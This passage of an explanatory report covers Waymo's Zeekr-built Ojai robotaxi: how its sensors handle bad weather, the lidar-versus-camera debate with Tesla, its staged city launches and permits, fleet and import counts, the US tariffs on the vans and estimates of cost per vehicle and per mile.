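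For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving models need more data because the important situations are rare. Small models suit a robotaxi, whose computer has to react in a fraction of a second.

### Glare, rain and spray

Waymo uses several kinds of sensors mainly because bad conditions affect each kind differently. Darkness, low sun and oncoming headlights degrade a camera's image. Lidar and radar emit their own signals, so they work about as well at night as in daylight. At a talk in summer 2026, Dolgov showed examples of children chasing dogs across an unlit street and people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night. The camera images were almost useless and the lidar images were clear, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only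 self-driving falls short* (2026).

The van depends on its cameras to detect colour. If the sun washes out a traffic light, lidar can locate the pole but can't detect whether the light is red, so the cameras need to handle very bright and very dark areas in the same image. Waymo says its new cameras capture detail in deep shadow even with high beams shining into them.

Lidar works less well in fog and heavy rain because droplets scatter the laser light. Dolgov said lidar may do better or worse than a camera, depending on the size of the particles. These conditions hardly affect radar, which can detect cars on a foggy freeway that are invisible to the cameras. Radar gives a coarser picture, but this matters less for detecting a car 150 metres ahead than for detecting a child beside the kerb.

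At freeway speeds, laser pulses can also reflect off spray from other vehicles and produce points where there is no solid object. Very shiny road signs can distort the point cloud too. Waymo says it has redesigned how its lidar sends out light and processes the reflections to reduce both problems, but it has not published before-and-after measurements.

### Keeping the sensors clean

A human driver can look around a smear on the windscreen, but a blob of mud may cover a small lens completely. A robotaxi may also spend many hours on the road with nobody to wipe it. The Ojai has several ways of keeping its sensors clear:

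- Heating elements warm the sensor covers, which melts snow and ice and clears condensation.
- Small wipers push away water, slush and loose snow. They work like the ones on a windscreen.
- Sprayers wash off the dried mud and road salt that a dry wiper would only smear.
- Water-repellent coatings make drops bead up and run off.

Waymo can vary this equipment for different climates. SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* reports that the sixth generation has wipers and stronger heaters.

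Cleaning doesn't always work. Dolgov described a Waymo car that picked up a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove, and used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. The other sensors served as a backup in this case, and Waymo's posts call this "redundancy". Dolgov, however, says that different kinds of sensor are not backups for one another, because the software uses them all at once.

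### Driving on snow and ice

Even when the sensors are clean, snow hides things they are meant to detect and changes how the van responds to its brakes. When Collison asked which driving skills transfer least well to new places, Dolgov named cold weather, because it affects the hardware, the AI and the control of the van on slippery surfaces.

Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road, and detect when the tyres are losing grip. The software then adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. Each vehicle can also share information it gathers about the roads with the rest of the city's fleet.

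A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks as grip improves. At 25 mph, a car on dry tarmac needs about 9 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on, and on packed snow it needs about 32. Slowing to 15 mph brings the distance on snow down to about 11 metres. (This takes typical friction values of 0.7 and 0.2, and the real values vary a good deal.)

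By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It had also practised skids on closed courses and simulated a snowy Bourbon Street in New Orleans. Its snow mileage is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of miles it has driven in other weather, and most of its customers live in warm cities.

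Outside experts see problems that better sensors won't solve. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that software may misread signs and lane markings partly covered by snow unless it has been trained on such examples. Westword quotes another expert, Zhu, who says black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors." Zhu also says people use subtle cues, such as the edge of a snowbank, to judge where the road ends.

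Waymo's method of detecting a loss of grip helps with black ice only once a tyre is on it. Sharing the information would protect the vans that follow more than the one that found the ice. *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) reports that experts consider these problems solvable with more training data and time.

### When the van cannot continue

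If a road is closed or blocked, the Ojai can plan another route or turn around. If it loses a sensor but can still drive safely, it can return to a depot. If it can do none of these, it has to bring itself to a safe stop, like any Level 4 vehicle. Waymo staff can assist remotely.

When many vehicles meet the same problem at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, Waymo may have to suspend the whole service.

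It did so in six cities in spring 2026, when its cars struggled with flooded roads, as InsideEVs reported shortly before the Ojai opened to the public. Flooding is probably hard for the same reason that black ice is. Cameras, lidar and radar detect the water's surface, but the danger depends on how deep the water is.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla believes that a car can drive itself with cameras and no lidar or radar. The two companies' software is more alike than their supporters often suppose. Understanding AI notes that both now use large neural networks trained "end to end", meaning that errors in the final driving decision are used to correct the whole network. Waymo adds a module for fast, precise measurement that relies largely on lidar.

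Tesla's first argument is that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so cameras and a powerful enough computer should be able to drive too. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces this position back to 2016. Tesla stopped fitting radar in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as "expensive and unnecessary," according to Carscoops (2026).

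Cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car it sells, and those cars can supply examples of rare situations from all over the world. The US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (FSD), covers about 3.2 million vehicles, while Waymo had about 3,000 in March 2026. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at about ten times that of a comparable Tesla and says this limits how fast Waymo can grow.

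Waymo's own research lends the data argument some support. Baniodeh and colleagues found that driving models need a great deal of data for their size, probably because rare events matter so much. Waymo replies that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. A human supervisor may correct a problem before it develops, and then engineers never learn what the software would have done. Waymo also disputes the cost argument, since each generation of its hardware has been much cheaper than the last.

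Dolgov accepts that cameras can roughly match a human driver and are a sensible basis for a driver-assistance product. He also acknowledges, in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), that more sensors mean more complexity. But he argues that a camera-only system improves quickly at first and then levels off before it is safe enough to drive alone. Engineers often describe reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth, and Dolgov says it takes about ten times as much work.

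If he is right, an impressive demonstration is little evidence of whether a camera-only car will ever be good enough. But a camera-only car might be safer than human drivers even if its vision were no better than theirs, because a computer doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and it can watch in every direction at once. The two companies mainly disagree about how much of the remaining danger comes from poor sensing.

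The most relevant outside evidence is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which identified nine Tesla crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla says a new way of processing camera data removes the problem of glare. It also calculated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced that update or in which cars.

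NHTSA has since moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Musk once conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would outperform cameras alone, but said no radar at the time was good enough, according to the same article. Imaging radar of the kind on the Ojai has since become much cheaper.

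These findings show that glare and dust can cause a camera-only system to fail on real roads, but not that it must always fail. FSD relies on a human to supervise, the investigation includes cars from as far back as 2016, and NHTSA did not test how a car with lidar would have performed in the same places.

Electrek also points to the companies' crash records, which strongly favour Waymo. Those records can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two services also differ in their maps, software, streets and safety procedures. Tesla also has far less mileage to compare. By August 2026, it had reported 380,000 miles with no human driver or supervisor, against about 220 million for Waymo.

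A fairer test would change only the sensors. Waymo could run its own software in simulation with and without lidar and radar data, retraining it each time to make the comparison fair to the camera-only version. Dolgov's claim that the curve flattens early suggests that Waymo's engineers have made a similar comparison, but the company's posts include no numbers from it.

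## Where has it been tested, and where can people ride in it?

The public can ride in the Ojai in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Diego, Las Vegas and Denver. In the first four, anyone can request a trip through Waymo's app, though in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix the car that comes may be a Jaguar. Waymo was apparently still admitting riders from a waiting list in Denver in late October 2026, and may have been doing the same in Las Vegas. It does not appear to have announced a change in either city since.

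### The stages of testing

Waymo brings a new vehicle into service in roughly five stages.

1. On closed courses and in simulation, engineers can repeat a dangerous event, such as a skid, as often as they like. Success shows that the van can handle the situations they thought of.
2. On public roads, with an autonomous specialist at the wheel, the van meets situations that nobody planned. The specialist can take over at any moment.
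3. On rider-only trips for employees, nobody in the van is there to take over. These trips also test the other things a human driver does, such as finding the passenger and noticing an open door.
4. Selected members of the public ride next. They behave less predictably than employees and have less reason to overlook faults.
5. Once the service is open to everyone, it has to cope with tourists, crowds leaving a stadium and more requests than there are vehicles.

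The second stage produces a lot of mileage, but it is weaker evidence than the mileage suggests. Waymo explains in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a request to California regulators, that specialists may take over for safety, to obey traffic law or to respect "community values", and that they are more likely to do so in unusual traffic. The miles the software drives by itself at this stage therefore leave out some of the hardest moments.

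In Denver, Waymo added a step between the second and third stages. Westword reports that employees first sat behind the wheel, then moved to the passenger seat, and finally let the vans drive empty.

Waymo decides when to move to the next stage, within the limits the state sets. Its spokesman, Bonelli, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that each city has to meet "stringent" internal statistical targets for safety and ride quality. Waymo has published a paper on its criteria for judging readiness, but it doesn't appear to publish each city's results, so outsiders mostly learn that a city has passed when the service opens.

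Waymo mostly avoided introducing the Ojai to the public in cities that were also new to its service. The van's first public riders were in cities where Waymo already knew the streets and where, according to Transport Topics, the weather was favourable. In Tampa, which was new to the service, Waymo started with the Jaguars it already used. Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas got the service and the Ojai together, but only after the van had carried the public elsewhere for about three months.

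### From supervised tests to public rides

When Waymo named the van at CES in January 2026, its tests in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Las Vegas were in their second stage. The third stage, fully autonomous operation, began in February. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026) dates the announcement to 12 February.

Reports conflict on which cities had employee trips early in the year. On 8 July, Waymo (2026) listed Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa as places where rider-only driving would "soon begin," which rules out several of the reported cities. The Las Vegas vans therefore still had specialists at the wheel six months after CES. The early employee trips were most likely in some or all of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, the three areas that got public rides first.

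On 28 May, Waymo announced that selected riders in those three cities would be able to take free trips in the Ojai in the coming weeks. It opened the van to all its riders there on 19 August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

Denver and San Diego followed on 1 September. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* describes them as the first markets with only Ojais. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) says the company will steadily admit people from a list of tens of thousands in each city, so Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* overstated the opening when it said that anyone could now hail a ride.

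Waymo began public service in Las Vegas on 14 September, close to the summer start it had promised the previous November (Waymo, 2025). It was Waymo's first public service in Nevada, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, calls the city's fleet the first to consist mainly of Ojais, but Denver and San Diego had started two weeks earlier with only Ojais.

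The van became available to many more people in October, when Waymo opened its San Diego service to everyone on the 14th and extended it north to La Jolla later in the month. Waymo also announced that the new silver Ojai would start carrying riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas within weeks, and later in "many more cities."

| City | Rider-only trips for employees | First public riders in an Ojai | Open to everyone | Vehicles |
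|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix | Probably from February 2026 | Soon after 28 May | 19 August | Ojais and Jaguars |
| San Diego | From July | 1 September | 14 October | Ojais only at launch |
| Denver | From July | 1 September | Not announced by late October | Ojais only at launch |
| Las Vegas | From July | 14 September | Unclear | Mainly Ojais |

It is unclear whether the Las Vegas service is open to everyone. KSL and Herger wrote in September that it was open to the general public. But when Waymo added Harry Reid International Airport on 21 October, it gave access to "current Waymo riders in Las Vegas" and said it would welcome more over time "before opening to everyone." The restriction may have applied only to the airport, or the whole city may still have had a waiting list. People with access could ride from the Strip to either of the airport's two passenger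 terminals.

Waymo opened to everyone in San Diego six weeks after taking its first riders there. The same step took about six months in Dallas and Houston, which opened to people on the waiting list in February, and a little over two months in Nashville. The van probably wasn't the reason San Diego opened so quickly, because Tampa took its first riders and opened to everyone on the same dates, using Jaguars. Waymo seems to be getting quicker at opening cities.

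### Which permits it needs

California requires the most paperwork of the four states where the Ojai carries passengers. A company there needs approval from two agencies:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and in which areas and conditions.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

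The CPUC has one set of rules for free pilot rides and another for paid service. To charge for rides with no driver, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders identify the right car, how they reach staff, and how these steps work for disabled passengers.

The DMV approved the Ojai for public service on 21 November 2025, before the van had that name. In the same decision, it added new territory, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo applied to the CPUC on 28 January 2026, and the CPUC ruled on 14 August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The CPUC had decided each of Waymo's two previous expansion requests in less than two months. This time, its staff asked in May for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders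 when the service breaks down.

The wait helps explain why the first public trips were free. Waymo said it wanted feedback, but it also wasn't allowed to charge for Ojai rides in California until 14 August, five days before it opened the van to all riders. Feedback was probably a real reason too, since Waymo also made the rides free in Phoenix, where the CPUC has no authority.

San Diego's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transit System, protested against the application. It feared that stalled Waymo cars would block buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Both the agency and its taxi committee warned of harm to the taxi trade. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support of the application, including groups for blind people, cyclists and victims of drunk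 driving.

The CPUC's staff set the protests aside without deciding whether the agency was right about the trolley tracks, because they could consider only whether Waymo's safety plan met the existing rules. The DMV is responsible for safety on the road, and the commission had already declined to give cities a veto. The staff referred the protesters to a separate proceeding on robotaxi policy, which was still open when the vans carried their first riders in San Diego.

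The other three states ask for less in advance.

- **Arizona** relies mainly on the company's own word. Before driving without a human, the company gives the state a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and a written statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. It also needs a permit to run a ride-hailing service.
- **Nevada** splits the work between two agencies, as California does. The company certifies to the state's DMV that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, and the Nevada Transportation Authority licenses it to carry paying passengers.
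- **Colorado** passed a law in 2017 that allows self-driving vehicles anywhere in the state if they can obey state and federal road rules. Waymo chose the boundaries of its Denver service itself. It does need state permission to carry paying passengers, and taxi companies have challenged part of that permission.

In Colorado, a police officer can pull over an empty Ojai but can't ticket it for a moving violation, because state law doesn't treat the operating company as a driver. A State Patrol spokesperson confirmed this to The Colorado Sun. The vans can still get parking tickets. The lack of citations against Waymo in Denver therefore doesn't show that its vans have never broken a traffic rule.

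### How many are in service

Waymo has given few exact figures for the Ojai, so the count depends mostly on press reports.

- In late May, Waymo was launching around 100 Ojais, according to *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026).
- By the time it opened the van to all riders in three cities, the commercial fleet included about 300, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*.
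- The Colorado Sun put Waymo's whole fleet at 3,500 on 21 August. On that basis, about one vehicle in twelve was an Ojai.
- On 1 September, the new cities took the commercial fleet past 4,000, according to Axios.

The two totals come from different outlets, and the first may already have been out of date, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo added 500 Ojais in eleven days. No one appears to have published a count of Ojais in service since August, but the number must have grown, because two cities use only Ojais and a third uses mostly Ojais. Denver began with a few dozen, and Waymo plans to have hundreds in Colorado.

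Far fewer vans are in service than have been imported. Analysts expected imports to reach 5,000 by the end of 2026. Much of the gap comes from the time it takes to get a van ready for passengers after it reaches the port. Waymo has to fit and check the self-driving equipment in Arizona, then move the van to a city with a depot that can charge and clean it. In August it was still preparing its depots in Denver. Waymo uses some finished vans only for mapping and supervised tests. Until mid-August, it also had little reason to put large numbers of Ojais on the road in California, its home state, because the state's rules didn't let it charge for rides in them.

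### What riders and cities made of it

Most published accounts of riding in the Ojai come from journalists on short trips that Waymo arranged just before launch. They provide useful details but give little sense of what an ordinary week of rides is like.

The Colorado Sun's reporter found the van immaculate and roomy, and the ride smooth but rather slow, because it kept to the speed limit and stopped fully at every stop sign. A few passing drivers honked, but she couldn't tell why. When a door stayed open too long, a support agent asked over the speaker whether everything was all right. In San Diego, a Times of San Diego reporter had hoped to be amazed but found the trip "smooth, easy and uneventful."

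A reporter for Axios (2026) had a more awkward ride in Denver. A pedestrian waved the van on, but it didn't move. She waved again, then threw up her hands and crossed. Oncoming traffic had also stopped. Waiting was the safe choice, but a human driver would probably have understood the wave. The reporter would ride again, but warned that one company-arranged demonstration wasn't enough to judge the service.

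For some blind passengers, the main attraction is that there is no driver. Julia Cardenas, who leads the San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, said she never knows whether a human driver will turn away her guide dog. Waymo published her comment in its launch announcement, but the problem she describes exists whether or not Waymo publicizes it.

In an August poll by the Colorado Polling Institute, 58% of Colorado voters who had never been in a self-driving taxi said they were unlikely to try one, and 32% said they were likely to, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). This is consistent with a waiting list of tens of thousands, since even a third of a large city is far more people than a few dozen vans can carry.

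Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, welcomed the service as a source of cleaner air and investment. Denver's fire department arranged training with Waymo on what to do if a robotaxi gets in the way of an emergency crew. During testing, roadworks on Colfax Avenue, one of the city's main streets, had caused problems for some of Waymo's vehicles.

San Diego's worry about blocked streets also gained some support before the service opened there, when some Waymo cars stopped after the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours. Crews had to tow them because their batteries had died. Waymo keeps staff in every city who can switch a stranded vehicle to manual and drive it away.

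### Denver's first winter

Denver is the first city with serious winter weather where Waymo gives rides to the public. Axios lists snow, cold and elevation among the difficulties Denver adds.

Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025 with about a dozen vehicles, which Waymo (2025) said would include both Jaguars and Zeekr vans. Westword reported that Denver was having its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, so Waymo had little chance to test the vehicles on snow and ice. According to the same article, the Ojais arrived months after the Jaguars, so they may have missed part of that winter.

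Waymo told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would help its entire fleet (*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). PhillyVoice described footage that Waymo released of its cars in six places that winter, including slushy streets in New York and Detroit. Learning from other cities is reasonable for skills such as braking on ice, which don't depend much on the city. But Waymo's cars in Philadelphia and Denver had a human at the wheel that winter, so much of this experience belongs to the second stage of testing.

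When Waymo arrived, Morteza Lahijanian, who works on algorithms for autonomous systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, shared the common worry about snow hiding signs. He also told The Denver Gazette (2025) about a more local concern, that hail might damage the sensors on the roof. The Ojai's heaters and wipers don't protect the sensors from hail.

Waymo has also been more cautious in its legal filings than in its advertising. In its January 2026 application in California, it ruled out driverless operation of both the Jaguar and the Ojai when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway." The wording comes from an earlier application and doesn't bind Waymo in Colorado, but it suggests that the company may suspend the Denver service in a heavy storm.

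Suspending service in snow would protect passengers, but it would also leave them without a ride when they might want one most. Judging the vans' winter performance would therefore require both their crash rate and the number of snowy hours they operated. By early December 2026, Waymo did not appear to have published either figure for Denver.

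## How is it built, and what does each one cost?

A passenger-ready Ojai probably costs Waymo about $97,000 to $125,000. Zeekr's van accounts for roughly $38,000 of that, and the US import duty costs more than the van does. Waymo hasn't published what it pays for the van or its total cost, so these figures come from customs paperwork and outside estimates.

### From Ningbo to the Arizona plant

Zeekr builds the complete base vehicle in Ningbo, a port city on China's east coast. The vans travel by ship to the Port of Los Angeles and then inland to Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix. According to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026), they arrive without connectivity, self-driving sensors or the sensors' computing equipment.

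Waymo runs the Mesa plant with Magna, a Canadian company that makes car parts and assembles vehicles for other brands. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) gives the plant's floor area as 239,000 square feet, or about three football pitches. Workers there fit the sensors, the computer and the communications equipment. The plant started with Jaguars, but Waymo designed it to handle several models at once. Waymo also planned to add an automated assembly line as production grew.

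Waymo then has to check the whole system before the van can carry anyone. It doesn't list the individual tests, but one of them is presumably calibration, which records exactly where each sensor points so the software can use its data correctly. If a camera pointed a tenth of a degree away from its recorded direction, the software would place a pedestrian 200 metres ahead about 35 centimetres to one side of their true position.

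Vehicles for the Phoenix fleet can drive themselves out of the plant and pick up their first passengers less than 30 minutes later. Those for other cities can enter service within hours of reaching a local depot. Waymo gave these times in May 2025, when the plant was converting Jaguars. Many Ojais have waited much longer to enter service.

### How fast the plant works

In May 2025, Waymo said the plant would be able to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity. A year later, Waymo was still scaling up toward that capacity, which would mean at least 20,000 vehicles a year, or nearly 1,700 a month.

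Output in mid-2026 was far lower. Autonomy Markets, a podcast about the self-driving industry, estimated it at roughly 250 vehicles a month, or 3,000 a year, which is 15% of the lowest interpretation of the goal. Waymo and Magna don't publish monthly output.

Alvarez (2026), in *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy*, reports monthly counts by a hobbyist who photographs the plant from the air and posts the results on Reddit. In August there were 953 Ojais on the lot, up from about 500 in early June. Of these, 684 already carried Waymo's equipment, though the photographs can't show whether they had passed their checks.

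Those 684 vans are nearly three months of the plant's output at 250 a month. If most of them were ready, something besides the plant's speed was also holding Waymo back. Some of the wait was probably because California didn't let Waymo charge for Ojai rides until 14 August.

The plant has also been converting Jaguar I-Paces. Jaguar delivered the last of these to Waymo in early 2025, when Waymo still had more than 2,000 to convert by the end of 2026. So the 1,000 or so that InsideEVs (2026) described as still "on order" in January were probably cars Waymo already owned but hadn't converted. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* reports that the Jaguar fleet had reached roughly 3,700 by August. That is close to what Waymo had planned, so the plant should now have more room for Ojais.

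*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to expand from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. Adding 16,000 vehicles in a little over 14 months would take about 1,100 a month, which is more than four times the podcast's estimate and doesn't include replacements for worn-out Jaguars.

Waymo has also been aiming for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In August, its fleet of about 4,000 vehicles was providing roughly 500,000 a week, or 125 per vehicle. At that rate, a million rides would take 8,000 vehicles, twice as many as Waymo had in October. Autonomy Markets expected it to have only 6,000 by the end of the year, and each would have to provide about 167 rides a week to meet the target.

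*Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) reports that Toyota plans to assemble a robotaxi version of its bZ electric crossover and install Waymo's hardware at the same Japanese plant, Takaoka. This avoids sending the finished cars to a second factory, so they may never pass through Mesa. Service is due to start in Japan in 2027, followed by the UK and other markets, but Toyota hasn't said whether the cars will come to the United States.

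### Counting the imports

Forbes reported in early August 2026 that Zeekr had shipped more than 3,200 of the vans to the United States since 2024, more than 2,600 of which had arrived in 2026.

Forbes used records from ImportGenius, a company that collects shipping data. Its analysts went through bills of lading, the documents a carrier issues for each cargo, and counted the vans that had come through the Port of Los Angeles. They included only documents that named Zeekr or the CM1e, Zeekr's code for the Ojai's base vehicle. Newmobility.news notes that the count of 3,200 vans is therefore a minimum, because it would have missed any that were described more vaguely.

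According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs*, Waymo has not confirmed the number and is not named in the customs records as the consignee, the party receiving the goods. An importer can keep its name out of the published data by using an agent or asking US customs to withhold it.

The other evidence that the vans are Waymo's is strong. Zeekr has no other known American customer for them, and hundreds have arrived at Waymo's plant. Waymo (2026) also listed one of its vehicles as a "2025 Zeekr CM1e" in a report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about a crash in Los Angeles that January.

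MoffettNathanson, a research firm that also tracks shipping data, expected Waymo to have imported 5,000 vans by the end of 2026. If 2,600 vans arrived in the first seven months of the year, or about 370 a month, five more months at that rate would add about 1,860 and bring the total to roughly 5,060. The forecast therefore depends on imports continuing at about the same pace, and it would be wrong if Waymo slowed down or hurried to beat new restrictions. No newer count appears to have come out by early December.

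In August, 953 of the 3,200 imported vans were at the Mesa factory and about 300 were in the commercial fleet, which leaves about 1,950. Testing, mapping and unopened depots account for some of those. The rest may have been in storage, either near the port or inside buildings, where an aerial photograph can't show them. CarScoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* calls the split "anyone's guess."

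### Which tariff applies

Press reports give the duty on the vans as either 102.5% or 127.5%. The gap is exactly the size of one of the three duties that the United States has placed on cars like these:

| Duty | Rate | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary duty on imported passenger cars | 2.5% | Before the partnership |
| Section 301 duty on Chinese electric cars | 100% | 27 September 2024 |
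| Section 232 duty on imported cars | 25% | 3 April 2025 |

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government respond to unfair trade practices. The duty on Chinese electric cars under this law used to be 25%. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the Biden administration was about to quadruple it, and the 100% rate took effect that September. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that the government considers a threat to national security. President Trump used it in March 2025 to impose a 25% duty on imported cars, on top of any duties that already applied.

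On this reading, the rate was 102.5% until early April 2025 and has been 127.5% since, unless the government has changed one of the duties. Most of the vans came in 2026, so the higher rate would apply to at least four in five of them. Neither rate includes the temporary duties the government placed on Chinese goods in 2025, which may have made some of the earlier vans even more expensive.

The reports that use 102.5% don't explain why the Ojai would be exempt from the 25% duty. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* credits its story to Forbes, yet Newmobility.news, CarScoops and Electrek all give Forbes's figure as 127.5%. So 127.5% is the likelier rate, but confirming it would require Waymo's customs entries, which aren't public.

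Sources also disagree about the value that the duty applies to. The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* claims that Waymo pays duty on only $10,000 to $20,000 per van, because it imports stripped-down bodies rather than finished cars. CarScoops reports that the value on import declarations is around $38,000, close to a $39,000 price in China. The declarations are better evidence. The vans also arrive drivable, with a motor and a 93 kWh battery, and $10,000 would be a remarkably low price for that.

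### What one van costs

The calculation adds the duty to the declared value of $38,000. The last two rows also add the cost of the Waymo Driver, one using the low figure and the other the high figure.

| | Duty at 102.5% | Duty at 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Duty | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Base vehicle after duty | $76,950 | $86,450 |
| With a $20,000 Driver | $96,950 | $106,450 |
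| With a $25,000 Driver | $101,950 | $111,450 |

Other published totals differ slightly because they start from different vehicle prices. CleanTechnica's figure of about $78,000 after duty fits a van worth $38,500, and Newmobility.news gets $89,000 from a price of $39,000 and the higher duty rate.

Waymo's widely quoted figure of "under $20,000" covers only the self-driving hardware. A finished robotaxi costs about five times as much. The $25,000 figure in other reports is a rough outside estimate that, according to CleanTechnica, excludes the cost of installation.

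The table also leaves out sea freight, transport to Arizona and whatever Magna charges, so Morgan Stanley's estimate of roughly $125,000 per Ojai may be closer to the full cost. That is $13,500 to $28,000 more than the table's totals, which seems plausible for shipping and fitting, although The Next Web's account of the estimate doesn't break it down.

Morgan Stanley put the Jaguar robotaxi at about $200,000, so an Ojai would save Waymo $75,000, or 37.5%. Electrek expects an Ojai to cost less than half as much as a Jaguar. That would be true only in the cheapest case in the table, which assumes the lower tariff and the lower price for the Driver.

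Zeekr's van is much cheaper than the Jaguar base car when it leaves the factory, but slightly more expensive when it reaches Mesa. It costs Waymo between $77,000 and $86,500 after a 127.5% tariff, while The Next Web puts the Jaguar's price at $75,000. All of the saving must therefore come from the self-driving equipment and the work of fitting it, which together account for about $125,000 of the Jaguar's estimated cost. Electrek also treats the saving as a sign of how cheaply China can build electric cars, even after the tariff, but these prices don't really support that.

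Waymo can afford the duty, at least for now. The duty on 5,000 vans would be $195 million to $242 million. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, and DiMauro reports that the company will spend part of the loan on vehicles. At $97,000 to $125,000 each, another 16,000 vehicles would cost $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

Grayson Brulte, a presenter of Autonomy Markets, calls the choice of the van an "unforced error," mainly because of the politics. Newmobility.news argues that dropping the van might cost more than the tariffs, because Waymo designed its sixth-generation hardware around it and began developing it with Zeekr years before the United States raised the tariffs. Money already spent on development isn't in itself a reason to continue, but without the Ojai, Waymo would have had no vehicle ready for the new Driver in 2026.

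### Cost per mile

A robotaxi's purchase price matters less the further it drives. The vehicle cost per mile is the price divided by the number of miles the vehicle covers before Waymo retires it:

| Lifetime mileage | Ojai at $97,000 | Ojai at $125,000 | Jaguar at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.97 | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| 200,000 | $0.49 | $0.63 | $1.00 |
| 300,000 | $0.32 | $0.42 | $0.67 |
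| 500,000 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.40 |

This assumes that the vehicle is worth nothing at the end and never needs a new battery or new sensors. Nobody outside Waymo knows how long an Ojai will last, since the oldest ones in public service have been running for only about six months. Bonelli's remark that the Jaguars had hundreds of thousands of miles left suggests that Waymo expects an Ojai to last at least as long as in the middle rows of the table.

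The disputed difference in tariff rates looks small per mile. It is $9,500 per van, or about 3 cents a mile over 300,000 miles. The whole duty at the higher rate is about 16 cents a mile.

Durability matters more. A Jaguar at $200,000 would cost the same per mile as an Ojai at $125,000 if it lasted 1.6 times as long. Waymo has already paid for its Jaguars, so it also makes sense to keep running them as long as their repairs and energy cost less than a new van would.

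A robotaxi drives empty to its next pickup and to the depot, and passengers don't pay for those miles. If someone is on board for 60% of the distance, 42 cents per mile driven becomes 69 cents per mile with a passenger.

If a van drove 150 miles a day and gave 18 rides a day, based on the fleet's average of 125 a week, it would reach 300,000 miles in about five and a half years and complete about 36,000 rides. The vehicle cost per ride would then be about $3.50 for an Ojai at $125,000 and $5.60 for a Jaguar.

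None of this includes the cost of running the service. Waymo also pays for electricity, cleaning, tyres, repairs, insurance, depots and the staff who help riders and vehicles remotely. It pays for engineers and maps too, though their cost per mile falls as the fleet grows.

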